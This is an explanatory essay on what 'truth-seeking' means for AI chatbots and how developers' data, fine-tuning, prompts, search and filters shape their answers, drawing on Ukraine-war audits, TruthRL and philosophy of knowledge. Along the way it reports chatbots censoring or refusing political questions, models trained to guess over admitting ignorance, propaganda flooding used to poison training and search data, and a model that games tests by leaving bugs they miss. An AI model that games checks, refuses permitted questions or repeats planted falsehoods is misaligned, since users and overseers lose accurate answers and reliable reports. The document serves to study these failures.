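# Truth-seeking in AI systems and the influence of developers' views on what models treat as true

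## How a language model comes to give an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models, and many people now use them to learn about news, history and politics. Some companies describe their models as "truth-seeking", and in 2025 the United States government adopted the word too. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, an executive order sought to limit federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". On a plain reading of the word, a truth-seeking model would base its answers on evidence and change them if the facts or the evidence changed. But developers, the companies that build the models, select the text a model learns from, the answers it learns to imitate and the sources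 it consults, and any of these decisions can change what it presents as true.

On 21 July 2026, the staff of Russia Matters, a Harvard project on US-Russia relations, put the same nine questions to five chatbots from five countries. One question was which leaders or countries bear responsibility for the continuation of the war in Ukraine. Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) prints the answers in full. Lapathoniia, a Ukrainian chatbot, named Russia alone. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, put primary responsibility on Russia, then added that some analysts also cite Ukraine's refusal to cede territory and Western military support, and that others reject this view. Mistral, from France, divided responsibility between Russia "for escalating", Ukraine "for resisting" and the Western nations that send aid. The blog's summary lists Mistral as blaming only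 Russia, but the full answer contradicts this. China's DeepSeek named Russia and Ukraine. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, replied that it might be mistaken on some topics and had better remain silent.

Some of the other answers don't fit the explanation that each chatbot repeats its home country's line. Lapathoniia was the only one of the five to give Russia the advantage in the fighting, and Alice called the conflict a war, where the Kremlin's term is "special military operation". The differences may also be due to chance. A chatbot usually picks its words at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can get a different answer a minute later. When the Brookings researchers asked Arya, the chatbot of the conservative social network Gab, each of 80 quiz questions three times, its answers varied on 42.5 per cent of them. NewsGuard, a company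 that audits chatbots for false news claims, lists other factors in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, including the user's location, language, subscription tier and earlier conversation, as well as the date and the developer's latest update. The remaining explanations concern how each system was made.

### Pretraining

Developers first collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the penalty a little smaller. After trillions of such steps, the developer has a base model, which is a language model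 that has been pretrained but not trained further.

The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose a sentence opening occurs 100 times in the training text, and 70 writers complete it with a popular mistake while 30 complete it correctly. The average penalty is lowest, about 0.61 with natural logarithms, when the model gives the mistake a probability of 0.7 and the correct ending 0.3. If the model gave the correct ending 0.9 and the mistake 0.1, the average penalty would be about 1.64. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in which the endings appear in the text.

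Predicting what people would write often produces true answers. Most people who write down the capital of France write Paris, and those who get it wrong tend to give different wrong answers. A model also learns that the same opening continues differently in an encyclopaedia than on a conspiracy forum. The method goes wrong when many people share a misconception, or when somebody deliberately floods the web with false claims. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports NewsGuard's finding that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network produced an average of 18,000 articles for each false claim, spread over 150 websites in 46 languages, and argues that algorithms treat such volume as corroboration. The figure measures the effort put into flooding the web, not how much it affected any particular model, and a developer can remove duplicates or exclude whole sites before training.

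So the developer in effect decides whose writing counts and how often. Outsiders see very little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their flagship models of May 2025. On average, the companies met 31 per cent of the indicators on how they acquired their data and 15 per cent of those on the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages and subjects. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Some companies disclose little even though they release their models' weights, which lets anyone download and run the models. DeepSeek and Alibaba both do this, and Stanford CRFM's official summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives them 32 and 26 points out of 100.

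### Fine-tuning

A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Developers make it answer reliably by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset.

This usually happens in two steps. First, people or other AI models write example answers, and the model learns to predict these just as it learned to predict web pages. Second, raters compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which are better. The developer trains another model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly (the formula is in the later section on fine-tuning). Raters who check facts will reward correct answers, but raters in a hurry may reward an answer merely for sounding confident.

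The developer writes the guidelines and picks the raters, who use their own judgment in applying them. The guidelines matter a great deal on political questions, because the developer can use them to tell raters to prefer an answer that takes a position, one that sets out several positions, or a refusal. Claude's use of "some analysts" and "others" looks like the result of such a preference, though a single answer cannot establish that. Brookings researchers found a change of this sort between two Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered their political quiz questions, always with added context, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often, even after repeated prompting. The researchers could observe only the models' behaviour, and inferred from it that Anthropic may have added safeguards.

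### Instructions, search and filters

After training, the developer can still change a model's answers without changing its weights. The easiest way is through the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. It may set the tone, forbid certain topics or tell the model how to handle political questions. The developer writes the system prompt for its own chatbot, but a company that builds a product on another developer's model usually writes its own. A new system prompt takes effect immediately, as several incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok showed in 2025.

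Some developers publish these instructions. Wan and colleagues give a developer a point for disclosing the default system prompt of at least one product. They group this indicator under "model behaviour policy" with three others, which cover the behaviours the developer permits, the style of response it wants, and whether users can see the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. The table shows the share of indicators that eight of the 13 companies met.

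| Developer and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Model behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 75% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 75% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 75% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 67% |

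Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the scores describe mid-2025. The gap between the columns is wide for nearly every company. Developers usually publish how they want a model to behave, which is useful, but readers cannot tell from that whether training achieved this.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, a step called retrieval. The product runs a query and adds passages from the results to the text the model uses to write its answer. Retrieval was visible when Russia Matters asked Lapathoniia who benefits from the war, because the answer referred to "the Quora article" and to another on the military economy of Afghanistan. The developer chooses the search engine, the ranking and any list of blocked sites, but the results also depend on what publishers have put online. When reliable outlets have written little on a subject, propagandists can fill the gap,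 which researchers call a data void. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the invasion in five languages, and almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state.

Euronews (2026) reports on a more recent test in which researchers deliberately targeted the voids. They drafted prompts from the stories of R-FBI, an organisation under American and EU sanctions, and put them to models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. According to Carl Miller of the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media, the models treated lurid inventions as "legitimate parts of a debate". Such prompts lead a search engine straight to the propaganda, so the test is better evidence of how the products fail under pressure than of what an ordinary user would see. Users can generally see which pages a chatbot cites, but not how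 it ranked them or what it left out.

The last stage is a filter, a separate program that checks the question or the finished answer and can block it. Users rarely see a filter act. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports one case in *Russia's war in Ukraine*. Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the audit project Policy Genome, asked Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice first gave a factually correct response, then overwrote it with a statement that it could not respond. Samokhodskyi (2026) says in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* that he captured this on video. The order of events suggests that the model produced the right answer and a second component removed it, since a model fine-tuned to refuse would more likely have refused from the first word.

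### Three kinds of question

How much this matters depends on what the user asked. Some factual questions are settled. Russian troops occupied Bucha, a town near Kyiv, in March 2022, and United Nations investigators and reporters documented the killing of civilians there. Ukraine did not stage the killings, and a chatbot that says it did is wrong.

The evidence on other factual questions is disputed. Russia Matters asked who was winning in mid-July 2026. Alice cited an estimate from DeepState, a Ukrainian group that tracks the front line, that Russia had gained about 15 square miles in four weeks, and one from *The Economist* that Ukraine had gained roughly 19 over nearly the same period. The question has a correct answer, but careful people could read the evidence differently, and a good response gives some idea of how uncertain it is.

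Other questions depend on values, such as who is responsible for the war's continuing. Mistral and Lapathoniia could give the same answers about every troop movement and arms delivery and still differ on whether a country that resists an invasion shares responsibility for the fighting, and more evidence about the front would not resolve that difference.

Real questions are not always easy to classify. When asked what year the war began, four of the chatbots answered 2022 and Lapathoniia answered 2014, but all five mentioned both dates. Their answers differed in what they counted as the beginning. People can also disagree about how to classify a question. When Samokhodskyi asked who provoked the conflict, Grok replied that this "depends on one's perspective". He counts that as a failure because he regards Russia's role as the aggressor as an established fact. He is right about who invaded,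 but the word "provoked" raises issues beyond that, and somebody at each developer has to decide, explicitly or by default, how a model should treat such a question.

### Views and choices

Those decisions need not express anybody's opinion about the war. A developer's views are what the people in charge believe, or would like others to believe, and its choices are what those people do to the model. Developer influence is the difference those choices make to the model's answers when the question and the facts stay the same, regardless of the views behind the choices.

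Sometimes a model's answers match its developer's aims. Gab built Arya to be conservative, and it scored at the most conservative end of the Pew Research Center's political quiz. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, had a similar purpose and cited only a handful of conservative outlets. But it runs on the search engine Perplexity, and Brookings found that it scored as more liberal on both quizzes it took. A choice by Google seems to have had an unintended effect. Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of America's founders and of Nazi soldiers, and Brookings suggests this may have happened because Google overcorrected for racial bias in training.

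DeepSeek's results are harder to interpret. In Samokhodskyi's audit it was entirely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it used Kremlin terms in two of its seven answers (29 per cent). Someone at the company may have wanted this, but it could as easily come from collecting Russian web pages, many of them from state media, without much thought about their politics. Two answers are too few to support a conclusion.

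The motive is unclear even for Alice's overwritten answer. Samokhodskyi calls it deliberate censorship, although his methodology page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, describes the aim of the audit as "not to prove intent or infer causality". Somebody presumably chose to block the subject, but the refusal may not simply carry out the state's wishes. In The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024), the head of the Kremlin's human rights council complains that Alice will not discuss Bucha. Yandex may have been trying to avoid the trouble that either answer could cause.

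## What truth-seeking would require of a language model

When Alice replaced a true answer about Bucha with a refusal, it withheld the truth but did not state a falsehood. Whether a chatbot that does this can still be truth-seeking depends on what "truth-seeking" means, and people use the term for at least five properties. A chatbot might say what is true (truthfulness), say what it believes (honesty), state its confidence accurately (calibration), give answers that would have been different if the facts had been different (truth-tracking), or gather evidence and revise its answers accordingly (inquiry). A speaker can have one of these properties without the others, and a developer that trains for one can damage another.

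### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from researchers at Oxford and OpenAI, defines truthfulness and honesty as conditionals. A system is truthful if, whenever it states a claim, the claim is true, and honest if it believes the claim. A system is "undeluded" if all its beliefs are true. An honest and undeluded system must also be truthful, because it believes whatever it states and all its beliefs are true. In practice, the paper calls a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, since nobody who says very much is right every time.

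Being honest is different from saying what is true. Someone who sincerely says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is honest but wrong. A schoolboy who invents a train strike to get a day off is dishonest, even if the drivers have walked out without his knowing. Evans and colleagues describe a company spokesperson who tells the public something she believes but other staff know to be false. She has not lied, but the company arguably has. A chatbot is similarly made up of several parts, including a model, a search engine and a filter, and it may be unclear which part's beliefs should count.

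Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to truthfulness as well as honesty. You can check whether a statement is true by comparing it with the world, but to check whether it is honest you need to know what the system believes, and it is disputed whether current models have beliefs at all (a later section takes this up). They also describe a loophole they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for being honest and for making some false statement, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement. A developer could bring this about on purpose, and the model would then honestly repeat the developer's falsehood. An honesty test therefore cannot detect a developer's influence once it has changed what the model believes.

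A system can also satisfy truthfulness by saying nothing, because it then states no falsehoods. Alice's refusal therefore counts as truthful. Evans and colleagues accept this, and want developers to raise both the probability that what a system states is true and the probability that it would state any given truth if asked.

Nobody has a complete list of truths to check an AI system's statements against. The paper "Truthful AI" therefore proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised this. The standard rises as AI improves. Some body must decide what counts as unacceptably likely, and the paper warns that political interests could capture that body.

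In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) imagined a small society without writing whose members pool what they know, because each is sometimes in a place where the others are not. This pooling can fail if a hunter who has found prey keeps quiet to feed his own family, or if a careless observer brings back a false report. Williams named the virtues that prevent these failures Sincerity, which is saying what you actually believe, and Accuracy, which is doing your best to acquire true beliefs.

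Sincerity is close to honesty as defined above. Accuracy differs from truthfulness because it concerns the effort to find the truth, not the result. Most tests of chatbots measure only the result, although a careful investigator can be wrong because the evidence is misleading, and a lazy one can be right by luck.

### Calibration

An honest speaker can still mislead people about how much to rely on her. If a forecaster is wrong three times in ten when she sincerely says she is certain, she is honest but badly calibrated. Conversely, if her television station noticed her record and broadcast "70 per cent" whenever she said she was sure, viewers would get a well-calibrated number that isn't what she believes.

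A scoring rule can reward forecasters for reporting their real confidence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Suppose a claim has a 0.7 probability of being true. A forecaster who reports 0.7 loses 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, so her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 1.0, she loses nothing if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, so her expected loss rises to 0.30.

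The general formula for a claim with probability *p* is

expected loss = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects uncertainty that no report can remove. The term (*r* − *p*)² is the added penalty for reporting something other than *p*, and it is the same for underconfidence as for overconfidence of the same size. When *p* is 0.7, reporting 0.4 gives an average penalty of 0.30, as does reporting 1.0. Some other rules reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, reporting 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1.0 would give only 0.30.

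Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honest reports get the best expected score. Pretraining uses a logarithmic penalty, which is proper, but it rewards a model for estimating well what people write rather than what is true.

A system can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Suppose that half of 100 claims are true and a system gives each one a probability of 50 per cent. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, and its Brier score is 0.25. Another system gives 90 per cent to 50 of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 10 per cent to the other 50, of which five are true. It is equally well calibrated but has a better (lower) score of 0.09, because it can tell most of the true claims from the false ones.

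### Rewarding "I don't know"

Chatbots rarely attach a probability to an answer, and the simplest way for them to express uncertainty is to decline to answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to decline at the right times using reinforcement learning, which fine-tunes a model towards answers that earn a high score, or reward.

A common reward scheme gives a model +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model has a probability *q* of guessing correctly, a guess earns 2*q* − 1 on average, which is more than −1 unless *q* is zero, so the model learns to guess. TruthRL instead gives 0 for abstaining, so a guess earns more on average only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

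The training method samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model answers a question four times, giving three wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under the two-value scheme, all four score −1, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. Under TruthRL, the abstention scores 0 against an average of −0.75, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. If two of the answers had been correct and only one wrong, the average would be 0.25, and the abstention would score below it.

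The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, applied this to two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are Llama's results on CRAG when it could use retrieved documents.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
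| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-value reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL, three-value reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL's rate of correct answers was 3.7 points lower than the two-value reward's, and its error rate was half as high. On questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5 per cent of the time and was wrong on the rest, while some other methods were wrong nearly every time. The gain came largely from replacing errors with abstentions. Without retrieved documents, Llama's wrong answers across the four sets fell from 53.1 to 20.5 per cent on average, but its correct answers also fell, from 32.1 to 31.0 per cent.

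Wei and colleagues report that a "truthfulness score", the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, rose from 5.3 to 37.2 on CRAG. This score is also the training reward, so some improvement was to be expected. They also tested a reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining, and concluded that the neutral setting was best because it had the highest score. But the score counts an abstention as zero. If a user thinks an admission of ignorance is worth half a correct answer, the model rewarded for abstaining comes out ahead on the same figures, by about 52 to 49. The right setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and the developer makes that judgment. A developer could also reward abstaining more on politics than on chemistry, and users would see a model that answers chemistry questions but abstains on questions about elections.

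In these experiments, an answer counted as correct if another language model judged that it matched an answer key. Three different judge models gave similar scores, so the choice of judge seems not to matter much. But the answer key matters a great deal, because if it contained a developer's mistaken beliefs, the same procedure would train the model to repeat them and count that as a gain in truthfulness. The main results also come from small models and short factual questions, and may not carry over to long answers on disputed subjects.

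### Truth-tracking

A clock that stopped at ten past four is right at ten past four. Nobody learns the time from it, though, because it would show the same thing at five. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an extract from his book of 1981, made this kind of dependence the core of a theory of knowledge. On his account a person knows a proposition *p* if

1. *p* is true;
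2. the person believes *p*;
3. if *p* were not true, the person would not believe it;
4. if *p* were true, the person would believe it.

A belief that meets conditions 3 and 4 "tracks the truth". Condition 4 covers situations slightly different from the actual one, so it isn't met just because *p* is true and the person believes it. Nozick shows why it is needed with the example of a man floating in a tank while operators stimulate his brain to make him believe he is in a tank. The belief is true, and he would not have it if he weren't in the tank, so it meets condition 3. But it fails condition 4 because the operators control what he believes, and they could as easily have given him the opposite belief, or no belief about it, while he was still in the tank.

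A developer can have the same relation to a model. If a company writes the correct answer to a question into the system prompt, the chatbot will give that answer, but it would have given an incorrect one if the company had written that instead. Users get a true answer only because the company was right. Replacing "believes *p*" with "answers that *p*" makes it possible to apply Nozick's conditions without deciding whether models have beliefs.

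Nozick takes another of his cases from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A dictator is killed, the newspapers report it, and later editions falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick holds that the man doesn't know it, because he would have believed the denials, as everyone else did, if he had read them. A chatbot with a search engine is in the same position if it gives the right answer only because its search did not return false denials. Testers can check for this by adding such denials to the retrieved pages and asking again.

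Nozick had to amend the theory for cases in which it matters how someone forms a belief. Barrington (2020) retells the main case in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, a paper critical of the theory. A grandmother sees her grandson running about and believes he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him at home and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Yet she knows he is well, because she can see him. Nozick's solution is to hold the method fixed and ask what she would believe if he were ill and she looked at him.

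The amendment is useful for chatbots. A model that searches the news when asked who the pope is will give a new name after a new election. With search switched off, the same model answers from its weights, which depend on the facts only up to the end of its training text. But Barrington objects that Nozick never says how narrowly to describe a method. The grandmother's method could be eyesight, looking at her grandson, or watching him run. DeepSeek's could be answering questions or answering questions in Russian, and the choice matters because the audit described earlier found it entirely accurate in English but not in Russian. There may be no principled way to choose, so a tester has to state the test conditions and claim no more than they support.

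Two of Barrington's other objections suggest that truth-seeking cannot consist only of tracking. In one, he is certain that Socrates was not thinking about the new PlayStation when he drank the hemlock. Barrington would believe this even if it were false, so the belief fails condition 3 despite its excellent support. In the other, a patient chooses a medical test that overwhelming evidence has discredited, but the test happens to be accurate. His belief tracks the truth, but he had every reason to distrust the test. A model that relied on a disreputable website that happened to be right would be in the same position. The philosopher Fred Adams (2017) instead requires that a person's reasons for a belief would not exist if the belief were false. This requirement is easier to apply to a chatbot that cites its sources. An article on the Pravda network claiming that Ukraine staged the Bucha killings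 would exist whether or not the claim was true, so it is no reason to believe the claim.

Testers can change the evidence they give a model, though not the underlying facts, and see whether its answer changes. They need to check both that a credible correction changes the answer and that fifty more copies of a discredited story do not. If a model accepts any text it is given, its answers depend on whoever supplies the text.

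### Inquiry

A source can be accurate without seeking the truth. Someone who has memorised a good encyclopaedia will recite almost nothing false, and the editors checked each entry against the facts, but he has investigated nothing himself. He would not notice if two entries contradicted each other, and if the pope died, he would keep giving the old pope's name until somebody gave him the next edition. A thermometer does better in one respect, because its reading changes with the temperature, but it doesn't investigate anything either. A conscientious detective who follows every lead is seeking the truth, even though he may still arrest the wrong man.

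Inquiry means treating a question as open, gathering evidence that could settle it, including evidence against the answer one favours, and revising the answer in response. Williams has this in mind when he writes that the people in his imaginary society are "not just recording devices". They can consider how much effort a question deserves, and they need to resist believing what they wish were true. Truth-seeking includes judging how much effort to spend because every search has to stop somewhere. A chatbot would waste its user's time by reading 200 pages to confirm the capital of France, but it would be negligent to assign blame for a massacre after reading a single page.

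The fullest recent proposal for AI systems that inquire comes from inside a developer. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, are eight researchers at Google, six of them at its AI laboratory Google DeepMind. By an epistemic agent they mean a system that pursues goals such as acquiring knowledge without sustained human input, and whose actions change the information that other people rely on. They ask for three properties:

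- competence, which includes telling established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, keeping up with new information, and checking the reliability of other AI systems that supply it;
- falsifiability, meaning that the agent sets out the evidence for a conclusion and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold, so that people can prove it wrong;
- virtuous behaviour, meaning truthfulness, humility about the limits of its knowledge, and a disposition to pursue accuracy and revise beliefs.

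They would support these with outside institutions. Agents would carry verifiable credentials showing who made them, libraries and universities would maintain protected collections of human-checked knowledge, and the public would help decide how much error is acceptable. The paper acknowledges that the reasoning current models write out may be a rationalisation after the fact, which would make auditing it worthless, and that users faced with long explanations tend either to skip them or to trust the system too much.

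Marchal and colleagues say that AI agents are "not at present explicitly truth-seeking". They think agents don't independently question their own representations or look for evidence against them, and pursue accuracy only as a means, for instance because training rewarded them for checking that a citation exists. This is in some tension with the rest of the paper, which looks only at behaviour for the other virtues and sets internal states aside. The paper also cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman to support the view that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, so long as it tracks the truth reliably. By that standard, an agent's reason for checking a citation should not matter. The paper also describes research agents that already compare sources and backtrack when these conflict, which looks like the beginnings of inquiry. Tests can observe only behaviour. The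 next section discusses the separate question of whether a system must care about the truth for its own sake.

### The test of developer influence

All of these properties concern a model, its statements and the world, but not the developer. The most direct way to measure a developer's influence is an experiment that changes one of the developer's choices, keeps the question and the facts the same, and compares the answers. For example, the developer might train two copies of a model, with different instructions to the raters for each. Outsiders can sometimes run such experiments by changing the system prompt or by fine-tuning a model whose weights are public, but they cannot repeat the pretraining of a commercial model.

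When the experiment is impossible, the pattern of a model's errors can substitute for it. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar comparison in a more precise definition of an AI lie. They imagine many slightly different worlds, some where the facts differ and others where the speaker or the developer knew different things. Under their definition, a falsehood is a lie if, across these worlds, the statement closely follows what benefits the speaker and hardly follows the facts. Replacing the speaker's benefit with the developer's opinion gives a test of whether a model's answers follow the facts or the developer when the two differ.

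Suppose a tester has 100 true-or-false items and the developer is wrong about 20 of them. Models A and B each get ten items wrong, so both score 90 per cent. Model A has the same error rate throughout, with two errors on those 20 items and eight on the other 80. Model B makes all ten of its errors on the items the developer is wrong about.

| | Errors where the developer is wrong (20 items) | Errors where the developer is right (80 items) | Overall accuracy |
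|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) | 90% |
| Model B | 10 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 90% |

Each item has only one wrong answer, so a model that errs on one of the 20 items the developer gets wrong must give the developer's answer. A errs on 10 per cent of these items, the same rate as on the rest, so the developer's opinion has no visible effect. B errs on 50 per cent of them, which makes it no more accurate there than a coin toss. If B's ten errors had fallen at random among the 100 items, the chance of all ten landing among these 20 would be about one in 94 million.

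Accuracy on questions the developer gets right cannot show whether a system copies the developer's answers, however many questions are tested. Suppose a system copies its developer's answer on a random half of all items and works out the truth on the other half. On average, its results would match B's. On the 80 items where the developer is right, it would have copied about 40 of its 80 correct answers. Those copied answers are like the true belief of the man in the tank, and nobody could tell which they were, because the developer's answer to each of the 80 items is also the true one.

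B's pattern is strong evidence of a connection with its developer's views, but it doesn't establish the cause. The developer's 20 errors might be popular misconceptions that the company's staff and the model both picked up from the same culture. Giving the items to other companies' models would test this. If they fail on the same ten, the likely source is the text that everyone trains on. If only B fails, the cause is more likely something its developer did. Such tests also need enough items on which the developer is known to be wrong. With only 20, an observed rate of 50 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 27 to 73 per cent.

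Before seeing a model's answers, testers have to decide whose opinions count as the developer's, since a founder, the staff and a supervising government may disagree, and which errors to attribute to those people. A tester who reads the model's mistakes first and then searches a founder's old posts for a match will usually find one. To treat companies alike, testers could collect documented errors for each developer, combine them into one set, and test every model on the whole set. This method works only for questions that have a correct answer. It also misses unintended effects of a developer's choices, as may have happened with Gemini's images. Only the direct experiment would detect those effects.

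### Requirements, from easiest to hardest to check

The requirements below are ordered by how much a tester has to know or be able to change to test for them. A model can meet a later requirement and fail an earlier one. Meeting only the first three does not show that a model is truth-seeking, because a well-edited encyclopaedia with honest notes on its reliability could meet them too.

1. The model states few falsehoods about settled facts and does answer most questions about them. The tester needs an answer key that doesn't come from the developer, and should report correct answers, errors and refusals separately.
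2. Its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and its Brier score is clearly better than it would get by giving every claim the same probability.
3. It does not assert what it treats as false. This needs some independent evidence of what the model treats as true, such as whether it relies on the same claim in other tasks or tells other audiences something different.
4. Its answers change when good evidence changes and hold steady against bad evidence, including mere repetition. The tester has to control the documents the model sees, and to say which settings and languages the result covers.
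5. Its errors do not follow its developer's. The tester needs items on which the developer is known to be wrong, with other companies' models for comparison, or else the ability to alter the developer's choices and ask again.
6. On an open question it looks for evidence against its own draft answer, puts in effort that suits the stakes, and states what would change its conclusion. Here the tester has to examine the searches and revisions as well as the final text, and then confirm by experiment that the conclusion really does change under the stated conditions.

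## Whether a language model can aim at the truth

Some philosophers deny that a language model can want or intend to find the truth. On their view, even its accurate answers don't come from an effort to get things right. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow argued for this view in a 2024 paper, "ChatGPT is bullshit". They take "bullshit" from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, as a technical term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

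Their paper isn't about truth-seeking as such, but their argument applies to it with the addition of the first premise below.

1. To seek the truth, a system must aim at it.
2. A language model's only aim, if it has one, is to produce text that a person might plausibly have written.
3. Speech produced without concern for its truth is bullshit.
4. Therefore a language model does not seek the truth, and its output is bullshit even when it is true.

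### Soft and hard bullshit

A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, while a student bluffing through an essay on a book he hasn't read ignores it, though some of what he writes may be right. Frankfurt writes, in a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints, that such a speaker need not deceive anyone about the facts but does try to deceive them about "his enterprise", as the student does by pretending to report what he knows. Elsewhere Frankfurt drops this condition and describes bullshit as a lack of concern with truth. Cigarette advertisements with cowboys fit only the looser description, since the advertisers hardly expect anyone to think they believe the message.

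Hicks and his co-authors distinguish soft bullshit from hard bullshit. In a recorded explanation, *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries describes soft bullshit as anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, which is text produced without concern for truth. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it aims to produce convincing text, and that its sentences are true only when true sentences happen to be likely ones. The paper argues more tentatively for hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. Developers select systems that converse like people, and on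 some theories of mind this selection gives a system a purpose. ChatGPT's purpose would be to pass for a speaker with beliefs and goals, which would mislead people about what it is. This argument depends on disputed views about minds, as the paper acknowledges.

### Whether training fixes an aim

The argument infers the model's aim from the task its developer trained it on. The training program penalises bad predictions, but it doesn't follow that the finished model aims to keep penalties low, or that it has any aim at all. Similarly, natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but a squirrel doesn't bury nuts in order to leave descendants.

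Predicting text well can also require getting the facts right. A model that has to predict the answers at the back of a physics textbook does best if it can work them out. In the unrefereed preprint *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) discusses a model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, its predictions changed. Reynolds points out that the moves in Othello completely determine the position. News articles don't completely determine where a front line is, so the result may not extend to most of what people ask chatbots. Hicks and his co-authors could also reply that a good bluffer knows plenty of facts, so a model could represent the truth without aiming at it.

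Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for the argument in "ChatGPT is bullshit". The paper explains ChatGPT mainly as next-word prediction, but training on that produces only a base model. Developers then fine-tune the model to select for other things, and by the paper's own reasoning about hard bullshit, selection can give a system a purpose. If selecting for humanlike conversation gives a model the purpose of seeming human, selecting for correct answers should give it the purpose of answering correctly. The TruthRL experiments selected for correct answers on a small scale.

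Reynolds distinguishes two kinds of reward that people tend to treat as the same. A rater's score depends on the facts only if the rater checks them. When a developer instead runs a model's program or puts its proof through a proof checker, the reward depends on whether the work succeeds, so a convincing program that crashes gets no reward. But the tests may miss mistakes, and they cover only what somebody knows how to test, which excludes questions such as who is responsible for a war. The checking also usually stops when training ends, so a model that learned arithmetic from a checker still cannot check whether today's figures are right.

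Such training might make a model aim at passing tests rather than at being right. The two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the tests are good. But a model that finds a bug the tests miss would fix or report it if it aims at a correct program, and leave it if it aims only at passing.

The same reasoning suggests that a system doesn't have to value truth for its own sake to seek it. A chemist who wants only a prize can do careful research for thirty years if she expects the judges to check her results. Her motive starts to matter if she learns that they don't check, because the prize no longer gives her a reason to be careful.

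### Whether indifference needs a mind

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, objects that calling a system indifferent to truth is a category mistake if the system isn't an agent. Hicks and his co-authors anticipate a similar objection. They admit that a rock can't care about the truth either, and that calling a rock a bullshitter would be absurd. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like claims about the world, and that its design makes those sentences convincing.

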